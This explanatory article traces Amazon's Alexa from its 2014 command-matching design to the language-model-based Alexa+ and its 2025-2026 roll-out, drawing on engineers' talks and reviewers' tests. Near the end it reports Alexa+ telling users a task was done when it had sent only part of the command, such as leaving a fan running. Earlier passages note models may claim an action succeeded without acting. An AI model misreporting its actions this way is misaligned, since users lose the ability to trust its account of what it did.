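# Alexa.com: how Amazon brought its Alexa+ assistant to the web

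## Alexa from 2014 to 2022, and how a chatbot differs from it

On 5 January 2026 Amazon opened Alexa.com, a website where people can type to Alexa+, the newest version of its Alexa assistant. Amazon (2026) announced the site around CES, the yearly electronics trade show in Las Vegas, and at first limited it to customers in Early Access, the period before a general release. Until then, the browser was the one place where Alexa+ had been missing, according to Android Authority's *Amazon launches Alexa Plus website to bring the assistant to your browser* (2026). The site brought Alexa into more direct competition with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini chatbots.

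For most of its life Alexa was a different kind of program from those two. It took short spoken commands and matched each one against a list of things it could do. Amazon introduced it in November 2014 together with the Echo, an internet-connected speaker with microphones. To help build Alexa, Amazon had bought Evi, a British firm whose software answered factual questions, and Ivona, a Polish maker of synthetic voices.

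### One command through the original Alexa

Before someone says, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes," an Echo is listening only for its wake word, which is "Alexa" unless the owner picks another. According to Amazon's *Hey Samuel, tell me a joke*, a company article on a celebrity voice for Alexa, the device itself inspects the sound patterns in the room. It sends the request to Amazon's servers only after it detects the word or someone presses a button. A detector small enough to run in a speaker makes mistakes. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a guide for manufacturers, lists "election" and "Alexis" among the words that can set it off. The servers therefore check the wake word again. If they find a false alarm, or an Amazon commercial playing on the television, they instruct the device to close the audio stream.

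The next step turns sound into text. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon's engineers did this for "skills", the add-on programs that outside developers write for Alexa. The speech recogniser combined a general statistical model of which words tend to follow one another with a small grammar drawn from the phrases the skill's developer expected to hear.

Alexa then had to work out from the text what the user wanted. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* defines an intent as an action that fulfils a spoken request, and slots as the details that the action needs. The timer command's intent could be called SetTimer, as it is in *Timers and Such* (2021), a research dataset of voice commands. Its slot is the duration. Alexa converted durations to a standard notation, in which "ten minutes" becomes PT10M and "five hours ten minutes" becomes PT5H10M,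 according to Amazon's *Slot Type Reference*. Kumar and colleagues compared this structure to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. Written that way, a command to set a ten-minute timer would be something like SetTimer(PT10M).

If a slot was empty, Alexa could ask a scripted question to fill it. In an example from the same engineers, a customer said "Get me a cab" and Alexa asked where they wanted to go. Once the slots were full, Alexa sent the request to the program that carried it out. Amazon wrote some of these programs itself, such as the timer. For an outside skill, Alexa sent the intent and slots to the developer's web service, which returned a sentence for Alexa to read aloud or a stream of audio, sometimes with a picture for devices with screens.

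### Why unforeseen wording failed

Alexa matched text to intent in two ways. One part of the system stored the phrases that the developer had written and, according to Kumar and colleagues, guaranteed that Alexa would recognize every one of them. A second, statistical part made a best guess at everything else. The engineers wrote that a model trained only on a developer's few examples was unlikely to be of high quality, so they spent much of their effort on borrowing data from elsewhere in Alexa.

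Alexa therefore relied heavily on developers to predict what people would say. Amazon's *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values* advises them to list every phrase they think people might use. For a horoscope skill, it suggests "what is the horoscope" and "get me my horoscope", with variants that add "please" in different places. Alexa tried to generalise from such a list, but only to phrases that, in Amazon's words, "differ in minor ways" from it. "Are the stars on my side this week?" has almost no words in common with any of these examples. If nobody had written an intent for a request, Alexa had no program to send it to, however well it interpreted the sentence.

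Skills were also awkward to use, because a customer had to enable a skill and then call it by name, for instance by saying "Open Twitter" before asking for trending tweets. While the skill was open, the customer could not use Alexa's normal functions. Amazon's engineers designed skills this way so that a badly made one could not spoil the rest of Alexa, and they acknowledged that it made talking to the device less natural.

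Amazon knew from its logs how often Alexa failed because of the way customers worded requests. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) gave examples in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*. "Turn the volume to half" failed where "volume five" worked, and "Don't ever play that song again" had to be reworded as "thumbs down this song". The researchers had the system learn from customers who rephrased their requests. They divided three months of anonymised records from millions of people into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the last. They counted a session as a failure if the customer ended it by saying "stop" or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise.

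From these sessions they calculated, for each of Alexa's interpretations of a request, how likely a customer was to finish there satisfied and how likely to move on to each other interpretation. Alexa then replaced one request with another if customers who began with the first were more likely to succeed through the second than by staying with the first. In the paper's small worked example, about people trying to play the album *Despicable Me*, the first interpretation had a success rate of zero and the route through the better one had a rate of two-thirds.

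In a live comparison lasting over two weeks, the rewrites cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after release, helpful rewrites outnumbered harmful ones by 11.8 to 1. In one harmful case, the system changed a request for Lil Wayne's *Carter Five* to one for *Carter Four*, probably because the newer album had been hard to get for part of the three months and people had settled for the older one.

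This greatly improved how Alexa handled common mistakes, but it was a lookup table. It worked only when many customers had already had trouble with the same words, and every rewrite had to be a command that Alexa already understood.

### Echo speakers, shopping and losses

The Echo sold well despite this. By January 2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa in them, and a few months later customers could choose from over 90,000 skills, up from about 1,000 in June 2016. People asked for music, the weather, the news, alarms and timers, and kept shopping lists. From April 2015 they could also control lamps and other household devices. Most of these requests are short and worded much the same way each time, which suited the matching system.

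They also earn Amazon very little. The company had hoped to make money from spoken orders, both for its own goods and through partners such as Domino's Pizza and Uber. In August 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported that only about 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice in the first seven months of that year. About 90% of those buyers did not buy by voice again. That second figure is perhaps worse for Amazon, because these people had already got past the novelty and the set-up. They probably stopped because a speaker can only read products out one after another, with no pictures and no easy way to compare prices. This makes it a poor way to choose a pair of shoes, though it is tolerable for reordering detergent.

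Advertising did not make up the shortfall, because Alexa played no audio advertisements and those on Echo devices with screens did poorly. In 2019 managers called an all-staff crisis meeting and froze hiring in the Alexa division, which had employed more than 10,000 people the year before. By 2022 the division was losing billions of dollars a quarter, and Amazon began laying off large numbers of Alexa employees.

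### Two web addresses

The address alexa.com is older than the assistant. It belonged to Alexa Internet, a company founded in 1996 that Amazon bought in 1999. Alexa Internet measured web traffic, published rankings of the most popular sites, and sold subscriptions to more detailed figures, according to Engadget's *Amazon will shut down its Alexa.com web ranking site next year* (2021). The company's name alludes to the Library of Alexandria. Amazon's developers said the assistant's name does too, and they also liked the hard "x", which makes the word easier for a device to recognize.

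Amazon closed the ranking service on 1 May 2022. Visitors then found only a retirement notice, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon’s Shuttering of Alexa Ranking Service Hits Cybersecurity Industry*. The new 2026 site took over an address with a long and unrelated history, as Neowin noted in *Amazon brings back Alexa.com from the dead with a new purpose* (2026).

The Alexa assistant, meanwhile, had its own browser page at alexa.amazon.com, a control panel for Echo owners. How-To Geek's *How to Control Your Amazon Echo from the Web* recommended it for typing long entries into shopping lists, controlling music, and choosing sports teams and commuting routes for Alexa's updates. At first the page had every feature of the phone app, but by December 2020 it had fallen behind, and owners could no longer use it to rename or switch on a device.

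It is less clear when the page closed. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy wrote in *Alexa Plus’ website is live for some users*, an article for The Verge, that Amazon discontinued it in 2022, and that she missed being able to delete smart-home devices in bulk. Posts by users suggest a slower withdrawal. In February 2023, savaskorkmaz (2023) reported in *Amazon Alexa New Interface*, a thread on a home-automation forum, that a new page had appeared at the address and that the old one was still reachable but without its section for skills. In June 2023, someone answering robb199 (2023) in *Alexa and MAC*, a thread on Apple's support forum, still gave directions to the old version, which by then carried a notice that its functions would "continue to be reduced over time". Amazon probably began to retire the page in 2022 and kept a reduced version online until at least mid-2023. The same address now opens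 Alexa+, according to Amazon's *About Alexa+ on Your Browser*.

### What a chatbot does differently

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, during the layoffs at Alexa. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that uses a large language model to answer free-form messages.

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software generates text by picking one, adding it to the words so far, and running the model again. The original Alexa's speech recogniser also estimated which words were likely to come next, but only over short stretches and only to decide what the user had said. A large language model is trained on so much text, and takes so much of the preceding text into account, that its continuation of a question is often a good answer.

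This removes the list of intents. Someone can ask which of two recipes would suit a guest who avoids dairy, even if no developer foresaw the question. They can follow up with just "and for eight people?" because the chatbot's software sends the model the earlier conversation along with the new message. The software has to do this because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. The amount of text a model can take into account at once is its context window. Text that no longer fits is unavailable to the model unless the software has stored it and adds it back.

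A model that only writes text cannot start a timer. To do that, it has to work as an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in steps by using tools or websites. Developers give the model a description of the available tools, and the model writes a request to one of them in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, where the model can use it to decide on the next step. Switching on a lamp takes one round of this, while booking a table might take several.

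The lamp can still be the harder case to get right every time. With the original Alexa, once the speech recogniser had produced "turn on the kitchen lamp" and the phrase was on the list, the same intent and slot always followed. The recogniser itself could fail; Ponnusamy and colleagues found that it had transcribed the band name Imagine Dragons as "maj and dragons". An agent has to write the command afresh each time, with the exact name of the tool and of one lamp among perhaps dozens of devices. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different commands at different times. The model can also write a false report as easily as a true one, so it may write that the lamp is on without having sent any command.

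A chatbot may also fill in a missing detail with a plausible guess. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice assistants in rooms where several people are talking, includes a case that checks for this. The assistant has to set a patio loudspeaker to switch itself off, but the time is mentioned only when a neighbour says across the garden fence that outdoor music must now stop by nine. To pass, the assistant must set the loudspeaker to switch off at 21:00. If it missed the time, it must say so and ask, and inventing a time counts as a failure. The original Alexa could hardly have attempted the task, but it would have asked a scripted question when a required detail was missing.

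A large model also takes time to write its command piece by piece. Few people mind that delay when typing to a chatbot, but it is annoying when they are standing in a dark hallway waiting for a light to come on. Developers can reduce all these problems by checking each command against a list of real devices before sending it, or by routing the simplest requests to an older matching system. Both measures add work, because the system then has to classify every request.

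## How Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models, 2023 to February 2025

Amazon first showed an Alexa built on a large language model on 20 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. It announced a version that the public could use seventeen months later. The company struggled to make a text-generating model issue exact commands quickly, which was harder than making it hold a conversation.

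### The 2023 demonstration and the missed dates of 2024

David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, presented the new Alexa at the company's second headquarters, outside Washington. He opened with "Alexa, let's chat", asked how Vanderbilt University's football team was doing, and had Alexa write a message reminding friends to watch the team's next game. Amazon promised a free preview in the United States "soon", according to VentureBeat. Alexa switches on a Philips lamp or starts a song on Spotify using an application programming interface (API), a set of exact commands through which one program operates another. The model could reliably make the right API calls, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon's new Alexa devices get new LLM, generative AI spin* (2023).

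That description was premature. Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees for the Fortune article *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*. One said the new Alexa had failed Amazon's own criteria for release. Another, a machine-learning scientist, said language models handled API calls inconsistently and made things up, so it was hard to build anything that connected to many devices.

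The same employees described a shortage of suitable training data. Customers had learned to talk to Alexa in short commands, so Amazon had few examples of real conversation and had to generate artificial ones. A former research scientist said that Amazon had trained its model on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta had used 15 trillion for Llama 3, a leading model at the time.

Alexa's size made things worse. Separate departments handled music, the home, shopping and other areas, and each wanted to fine-tune the shared model, or train it further on examples of a narrower task. When the music department trained the model on songs, it lost some of the skill with lights and thermostats that the home department had added. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One scientist told Goldman that finding a balance among twelve departments was "almost a lottery".

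An Amazon spokesperson called these details dated, although many of the sources had left Amazon within the previous six months, and said the company was still testing the "let's chat" feature with small groups of customers. She also denied that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Claude, the model family made by Anthropic, a start-up in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. Later evidence supports Amazon's account of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+*, published when Alexa+ was announced, describes close work between the two companies throughout the previous year. Some of Goldman's sources may have left before that work began.

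Five people familiar with the project told Reuters (2024) that by August 2024 Amazon was planning to release the new Alexa in October. They expected it to run mainly on Claude, because early versions that used Amazon's own software sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a prompt and reply. Amazon responded that it starts with its own models and also uses partners' models.

Amazon did not release the new Alexa in October. In November, Fortune's *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) described more than a dozen pages of internal papers, which mentioned at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the new Alexa. The last was 14 November, four days before the article appeared. In a November memo, employees wrote that latency, the delay between a request and the response, "remains a critical issue requiring significant improvements".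 Testers had given the new version a satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5. Del Rey gives no score for the original Alexa, so the figure doesn't show whether testers preferred the old version.

Links to outside services were also behind. A document from August projected just over 300 skills at launch, compared with about 100,000 on the original Alexa, and its writers feared that customers would resent paying for less. Nearly 10% of the people who actively used Alexa on an Echo, or 3.8 million, had devices too old for the new version. Amazon spokesperson Lauren Raemhild said that some of the plans did not reflect the eventual product, but did not say which. She agreed with the employees that the main difficulty was getting language models to carry out actions accurately and reliably.

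Amazon had also kept outside developers waiting. On the day of the 2023 demonstration, Yoshitake (2023) promised them tools for building on the new model in *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa*. Sixteen months later, a co-founder of Wanderword, a Swedish company that makes content for Alexa, told the Financial Times he was still waiting for details. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025).

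### Exact commands from a model that guesses

A chatbot's answer can be slightly wrong and still help, but a command to a smart lock has to name one lock and one action in the manufacturer's format. A command with a small error either does nothing or opens the wrong door. A payment likewise has to go to the right seller for the right amount. In an interview for The New York Times' *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, contrasted the fixed rules of the original Alexa with the "stochastic", or probabilistic, behaviour of language models.

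Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on AI models, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations, or invented answers, had to be "close to zero". He said the services connected to Alexa received billions of requests a week. Even at one billion requests, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a million errors a week.

Early versions were slow and wordy. Rausch recalled one that took more than 30 seconds to play a song, and said the models were slow when they had to follow long instructions. A request for a ten-minute kitchen timer might produce a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers.

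Luu Tran, an Alexa engineer, explained the causes more fully at Amazon's 2025 cloud-computing conference. Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Tran did not date each change, so Amazon may have made some after February 2025.

His team began by giving the model examples of requests together with the correct API calls. This helped at first, so they added another example whenever they found a bug, but eventually the model became less accurate. It followed particular examples too closely or failed to follow other instructions, and some of the examples contradicted each other. Information about the customer's home caused similar trouble. The model needed a list of the lights in the house to turn on the right one, but that list made it worse at playing music. Without the right information, it might try to play a song on a speaker that did not exist. The engineers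 eventually removed many of the examples and chose more carefully what information they gave the model for each kind of request.

Speed was a separate problem, and some fixes for inaccuracy made it worse. Tran said that these models took at least a hundred times as long to produce a token as to read one. Models often do better if they first write out their reasoning, a technique known as chain of thought, but the extra tokens slow the response. Amazon's engineers used chain of thought to find faults during development and switched it off for customers.

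Tran's team found several ways to save time. The system stored its processing of instructions that stay the same between requests, so the model did not have to repeat that work. A small, fast model also guessed what to do while a larger one worked on the same request. Alexa began acting on the guess and dropped it if the larger model disagreed. This is safe for looking up a restaurant but not for buying a ticket, so the team restricted it to actions that were harmless or that Alexa could undo. Combining several small API commands into one larger command saved the most time, because the system then had to call the model fewer times.

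Amazon also kept some requests away from large language models. Tran said that "Alexa, stop" does not need one, and neither do some questions about a document that a customer has emailed to Alexa. Smaller, specialised models can handle these. A former manager had told Goldman that Amazon would have to run old and new technology side by side for a time, and that executives did not want to hear it. Amazon seems to have adopted a version of that arrangement, at least for the simplest commands.

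### What Amazon announced in February 2025

Amazon announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, at $19.99 a month or free with Prime, its paid membership (Amazon, 2025). Customers would be able to use it on Echo devices, in a new phone app and on a new website, Alexa.com (Fortune, 2025). The website launched ten months later. Rausch told reporters that Amazon had done much more than take a language model and start "jacking it into the original Alexa" (Tech Brew, 2025).

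Alexa+ gets its language models through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business that runs models from several companies and lets developers switch between them without rebuilding their products. At the announcement, Alexa+ used Claude and Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon had released Nova only in December 2024, and Prasad said Amazon had designed the models partly around the speed, cost and reliability that products such as Alexa need.

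A router decides which model should handle each request. Amazon presented it as the solution to the conflict between accuracy and speed, since it can send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a more capable model. The company did not publish the router's rules or how often it chooses badly. By August 2025, according to Rausch, the router had more than 70 AI models to choose from, including Amazon's own and those of outside suppliers.

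To act on a request, the chosen model uses what Amazon calls experts, which are bundles of APIs, instructions and other software for one type of task, such as booking tables, ordering groceries or controlling the home. Choosing an expert first lets the model pick from a few relevant commands instead of every command of every service. Amazon said that Alexa+ could work with tens of thousands of services and devices in this way, and could make several API calls in a row.

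This changed outside developers' work more than it changed the commands. Developers now describe what a service can do instead of listing phrases, and the language model works out when a customer wants it. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, gives the example of someone who wants rustic white picture frames of "around 11 by 17". The model turns this request into a structured product search. The last step is still a command with its details filled in, much like the original Alexa's intents and slots, but a model now writes it. Amazon kept the existing developer interfaces for music services and smart-home devices, so Spotify did not have to rebuild its connection.

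A language model's training data ends at some date, and the model can get earlier facts wrong. To answer factual questions, Alexa+ therefore uses grounding, in which software finds relevant, current text and places it in the context window, and the model bases its answer on that text. Amazon signed agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other news outlets to supply the text. Grounding reduces fabrication but cannot rule it out, because the model still writes the answer and can misstate the supplied text.

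Many businesses have a website but no API that covers everything a customer might want to do. For these, Amazon announced an agent that operates the website. In its main example, a customer asks for an oven repair, and Alexa+ goes to Thumbtack (a marketplace for tradespeople), logs in, arranges the visit and reports back. Amazon described this as "self-directed" navigation, but Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, explained that a business using the tool would define the steps and tasks that customers could complete on its site. Following prepared steps should make the agent more dependable, but it also limits the agent to companies that have prepared them. When Amazon updated its announcement in July 2026, it still wrote that Alexa+ "will be able to" arrange the oven repair, though the phrase may be left over from 2025.

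Alexa+ can also pass a task to another company's agent. The first such partner was Suno, whose software generates songs. VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa* reported that Rausch thought such an agent could work with Alexa+ even if it ran on a different model.

### One request through Alexa+

Amazon's example of a complicated request is booking lunch at a favourite restaurant, then texting a friend. A slightly longer request to an Echo uses more of the system: "Find a ramen place near my office, book a table for two at one on Friday, and text Maya where to meet me."

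Alexa+ starts processing a request when the Echo detects the wake word. Before the customer finishes speaking, it looks up the account and the device's time zone. It also converts the speech to text, and may transcribe "Maya" as "Mia" at this step.

The router then picks a model. Amazon has not published the exact order of steps, so this placement is an inference from the fact that a model must be running before it can choose an expert. The router presumably sends a three-part request like this one to one of the more capable models. If it treated the request as a simple restaurant search, a weaker model might find the ramen but miss the part about Maya.

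Next, the model chooses an expert. Tran called this probably the most difficult and important decision, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake. His example was "Let me know when Daisy doesn't get fed by noon", about a colleague's dog, which could go to an expert in notifications, reminders or calendars. The ramen request is easier because it clearly begins with a restaurant. Amazon has said that it has experts for reservations; the separate expert for text messages is an inference.

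The model now has to write a search command with the type of food and the location. If Alexa+ has no address for the office, it should ask for one, but the model could guess instead. The expert sends the search to an outside service and returns a list of restaurants to the model. Yelp and OpenTable were both launch partners, and Amazon has not said which would supply the list.

At this point Alexa+ probably suggests a restaurant and waits for the customer to agree. Amazon has not published a rule for when Alexa+ must ask, but in a promotional video the engineers showed, Alexa says "Want me to book a catamaran tour?" before going ahead. Asking takes a few seconds and gives the customer a chance to catch an earlier mistake.

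The booking command needs the restaurant's identifier, the number of people, a date in place of "Friday" and a time in place of "one". Ordinary software can catch some errors. For example, OpenTable's system would reject a booking for one in the morning if the restaurant were closed then. But it would not catch a booking at the wrong branch, because that booking is also valid.

If the ramen shop takes reservations only on its own website, Alexa+ would have to use the web agent. Judging from Amazon's description, the agent would fill in the same details on a form, and could fail if the page had changed or asked for something unexpected, such as a deposit. If nobody had prepared the site for Alexa+, the agent might not be able to use it at all.

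Alexa+ sends the message to Maya last. Amazon's engineers run API calls at the same time where they can, but this one presumably has to wait for the booking, because Alexa+ should not tell Maya about a table it failed to get. The model picks the contact and writes the text, so it may choose the wrong Maya or copy the time incorrectly, and Alexa+ cannot take back a sent message. The model also writes a reply to the customer, which could wrongly report success. Tran said that Amazon places safety checks on the models' inputs and outputs, but he did not say whether any of them compares the reply with the booking service's response.

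By a rough count, the model makes thirteen choices: two experts, three commands and eight details such as the date and the contact. If each choice independently had a 99% chance of being right, the whole request would succeed about 88% of the time. These percentages are hypothetical, not measurements of Alexa+, and a customer who is asked to confirm will catch some of the errors. But they show why Tran's team cared about small gains at every step, and why "turn on the lamp", which involves far fewer choices, is much less likely to fail.

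### Nova, Claude and the 70% figure

Two days after the announcement, Amazon was disputing how much of Alexa+ was its own. CNBC's *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (2025) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that Claude was behind the complex tasks in the launch demonstration, while Amazon's models did work that required less reasoning. They also said that Claude was handling the "vast majority" of customers' questions to the new Alexa.

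Amazon called the information false. A spokesperson said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests". The company gave no breakdown by difficulty. Early Access had not yet begun, so the conversations presumably came from employees and invited testers.

Amazon's figure is compatible with the claim about complex tasks, because most conversations with Alexa are simple. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, 80 might be simple and 20 complex. If Nova handled 70 of the simple ones and 4 of the complex ones, its share would be 74%, and Amazon could truthfully say that this included complex requests, even though Claude handled the other 16 complex conversations. A router that sends hard requests to a stronger model would tend to produce a similar split.

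The claim about the "vast majority" of questions is harder to reconcile with Amazon's figure. The sources spoke of questions while Amazon counted conversations, so the claim could be true if Claude's conversations were much longer. In the example above, Claude would have answered more than three-quarters of all questions if each of its 26 conversations contained ten questions and each of Nova's only one. The sources may also have been describing an earlier period. Nobody has published the data needed to check this, so the second claim is the weaker of the two.

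Several models may contribute to one request, so it is unclear what it means for a model to have "handled" a conversation. Rausch told VentureBeat that he could not say which model was behind any given response. When a reporter for TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered* asked him how much of Alexa+ was Claude, he said that Amazon always starts with its own technology, but did not say which model did what.

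CNBC's sources were anonymous, though what they said about complex tasks fits what five people had told Reuters six months earlier. Amazon sells Nova to other businesses, so it had an interest in presenting the model as good enough for Alexa. It also had a financial reason to use Nova where it could. One of CNBC's sources said that Amazon's investment in Anthropic had included some free use of Claude for 18 months, which had run out. More than a year later, Alexa still relied heavily on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026).

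## Early access in 2025: the roll-out, the first tests and the voice recordings

Amazon began letting customers in the United States use Alexa+ on 31 March 2025, about a month after announcing it. People who owned or bought one of four Echo Show displays (the 8, 10, 15 or 21) had priority, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Available for Over 1 Million Testers in the US* (2025). Customers asked to join, and Amazon notified them by email and on their devices once they had access. Alexa+ then also worked on their other compatible devices, including Fire TVs, and in the phone app. VICE (2025) reported that it was free throughout Early Access, even for people without Prime.

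### Who got Alexa+, and when

The first version lacked much of what Amazon had shown in February. The Washington Post reviewed internal documents about the delays, and Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features Amazon demoed* summarised its report. Customers could not order groceries or Grubhub takeaways, ask for gift ideas, or have Alexa+ make up a story for a child. Alexa+ also could not recognise family members on camera and remind them of their chores, and the browser version was missing. The documents suggested that many of these features would take two months or longer. Amazon said they did not yet meet its standards for release. Customers could already order an Uber, draft emails and ask Alexa+ to identify objects.

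In May, more than six weeks after early access began, Reuters searched dozens of news sites, the main social networks and reviews of Echo devices on Amazon's shop for people who had Alexa+. According to its article, published by Business Day as *Alexa+, tell me where you are* (2025), it found only two people who claimed to have used it, both on Reddit, and could not confirm their identities. Amazon declined to put Reuters in touch with any users, though it said it did not ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements. As evidence of use, Amazon pointed to a TechRadar story based on an anonymous Reddit post, which had since disappeared. Three people familiar with the product told Reuters that Alexa+ was slow to answer some questions, occasionally made things up and cost a lot to run.

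Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said on 1 May that more than 100,000 people were using Alexa+. A spokesperson now said that "hundreds of thousands" had access, mostly ordinary customers but also some employees and their families. The company also told The Verge that it was "simply wrong" to call the product unavailable (*Amazon claims its ‘constantly inviting’ new customers to Alexa Plus*).

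Amazon was probably right about that, although nobody outside the company could check its numbers. A few hundred thousand people are a tiny share of Alexa's customers, and few of them would post about it. By June, users had begun to describe Alexa+ on Reddit and Facebook, and Amazon said over a million people had access, according to The Verge's *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus*. None of The Verge's staff had access at that point.

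Access widened quickly after that. In July Amazon spoke of "many millions" of homes, and later in the year buyers of the newest Echo devices got Alexa+ automatically. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon had cleared its waiting list and was opening Alexa+ that week to anyone with an Echo device. A few very old models cannot run it, including, according to Stuff, the first two generations of the Echo speaker. Amazon's Daniel Rausch said in January 2026 that 97% of all the devices Amazon had ever shipped could run Alexa+.

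By then Amazon's figure was "tens of millions", but it is unclear what the company was counting. TechCrunch's *Amazon says 97% of its devices can support Alexa+* took it to mean people who could choose to upgrade. Amazon (2026) wrote in February that tens of millions had "joined" Early Access, which suggests they had accepted the upgrade. Neither number shows how many people used Alexa+ regularly, or how many tried it and went back to the original Alexa.

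### Better at understanding

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, got Alexa+ in July 2025. In *24 hours with Alexa Plus*, she described cooking salmon tacos with it on the first evening. She could ask which spices she needed while standing in front of the cupboard, instead of going back to the screen for each step. When Alexa+ told her how long to cook the salmon, she said "Set a timer for that", and it did. She could also pause, cough or change a request mid-sentence.

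Daniel Wroclawski, who got access in October, described a similar experience in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. He could ask for "the light over the sink" without having to remember that the lamp was called "the kitchen sink light". When he said that it was really damp in the bathroom, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. The original Alexa had often failed to understand his five-year-old son, who says "um" and repeats words, but Alexa+ almost always understood him.

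Both reviewers could give several commands in one request. Tuohy used one to turn off the hallway lights, set the upstairs thermostat to 78 degrees Fahrenheit and start the vacuum cleaner in the kitchen. Both also liked creating routines by voice. A routine is a set of actions that Alexa carries out at a certain time, on a spoken command or when something happens in the house. Setting one up in the app is slow. Wroclawski asked for his garden lights to come on if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ built a routine that does this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Tuohy wanted dimmed lights, relaxing music and a thermostat setting every evening at six, and also whenever she asked. That took a couple of minutes of conversation and produced two routines, because each can have only one trigger. Alexa+ offered to test the result, and it worked.

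Its answers to factual questions were less dependable. Alexa+ told Tuohy that a two-day ticket to Dollywood, a theme park in Tennessee, cost $84, when the park's website charged $122. It gave Wroclawski the wrong day for a snowstorm. It also told Tuohy that her taco recipe did not specify an amount of sour cream, although the ingredient list did, and then suggested one cup, which happened to be correct. Later it denied that they had talked about salmon tacos that day. Wroclawski uploaded a photograph of his mother's apple pie recipe, which Alexa+ recalled exactly at first. Two weeks later it could find the recipe only after extra prompting.

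### Three errands in Charleston

About a week into her test, Tuohy gave Alexa+ three jobs that required it to act as an agent. The outside services available to it were Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Uber and Thumbtack. She concluded in *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list* that it now understood her however she phrased things, but that its ability to carry out tasks "needs work".

Buying concert tickets went best. Her first question, about sports events, brought up a training session for young basketball players. She then asked which events in Charleston, South Carolina, Alexa+ could buy tickets for in the next month, and it listed about ten. She picked a concert by the singer Chris Isaak. Alexa+ found balcony seats at $98.15 each, asked how many she wanted, and took her to a checkout page with her credit card details filled in. She cancelled because she did not want to spend the money,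 and Alexa+ confirmed that it had released the tickets. Later that day the app warned her that anyone with access to her Alexa devices could order tickets. She would have liked the option of a PIN.

Alexa+ got the date wrong when Tuohy booked a restaurant. She first asked for dinner for two the next evening, chose a French restaurant from three suggestions, and then changed the date to "two weeks on Friday". Alexa+ offered her a table on Friday, July 31st, but that date was a Thursday in 2025. She agreed, and OpenTable texted her a confirmation for Thursday, July 31st. When she pointed this out, Alexa+ moved the booking to Friday, August 1st, and corrected her calendar.

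Alexa+ asked Tuohy to confirm, but she did not notice that the weekday and date it read out did not match. Ordinary software could have caught the mistake by comparing the two first.

Tuohy's last task for Alexa+ was to find an electrician for a sprinkler pump that kept cutting off her internet connection. Alexa+ listed several through Thumbtack, asked about the house and the fault, and said it was sending the request and she would get updates soon. Hours later she had heard nothing more from Alexa+, but Thumbtack had emailed her and the electrician had texted, asking her to call or text to arrange a time. In Amazon's oven-repair example, Alexa+ was to book the visit itself, but here it only passed on an enquiry and left Tuohy to make the appointment.

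She counted two failures in three tests. She thought booking the restaurant on her phone would have been quicker and more accurate, though with Alexa+ she could do it while cooking or folding laundry. A GeekWire reviewer also found such tasks easier to do himself.

Wroclawski's results a few months later were just as mixed. Alexa+ booked him a table at an Italian restaurant without trouble, and it added an event to his Google calendar for the first and third Tuesdays of every month. When he tried to order an Uber, it got both his home address and the destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when he then asked for it.

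The choice of services had hardly grown by then. In addition to Tuohy's four, Wroclawski found the travel-guide publisher Fodor's and Amazon's own paid emergency service. Grubhub, which Amazon had promised in February, was still "coming soon". Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, told Fortune in December that Alexa+ had more than 150 partners, but he was presumably counting companies that supply music or smart-home devices.

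### Slower, and less reliable with old commands

Tuohy wrote about Alexa+ again in late September, after using it for a few months, in *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough*. Some requests took up to 15 seconds, and she often waited more than ten for the weather or a song. Lights and the thermostat responded quickly enough, which she thought was probably because Alexa+ could reach them directly within the house through Matter, a common standard for smart-home devices. She found Alexa+ noticeably slower than the original Alexa, but did not publish timings for the original.

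Several commands that used to work had also become unreliable. "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" had worked on the original Alexa. Alexa+ sometimes told her that this required a routine, created one and did not run it. At other times it said "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried about a dozen times without a consistent result. The request needs two commands, one to turn the fan on and another to turn it off 15 minutes later. Alexa+ seems to have sent only the first while replying as if it had sent both.

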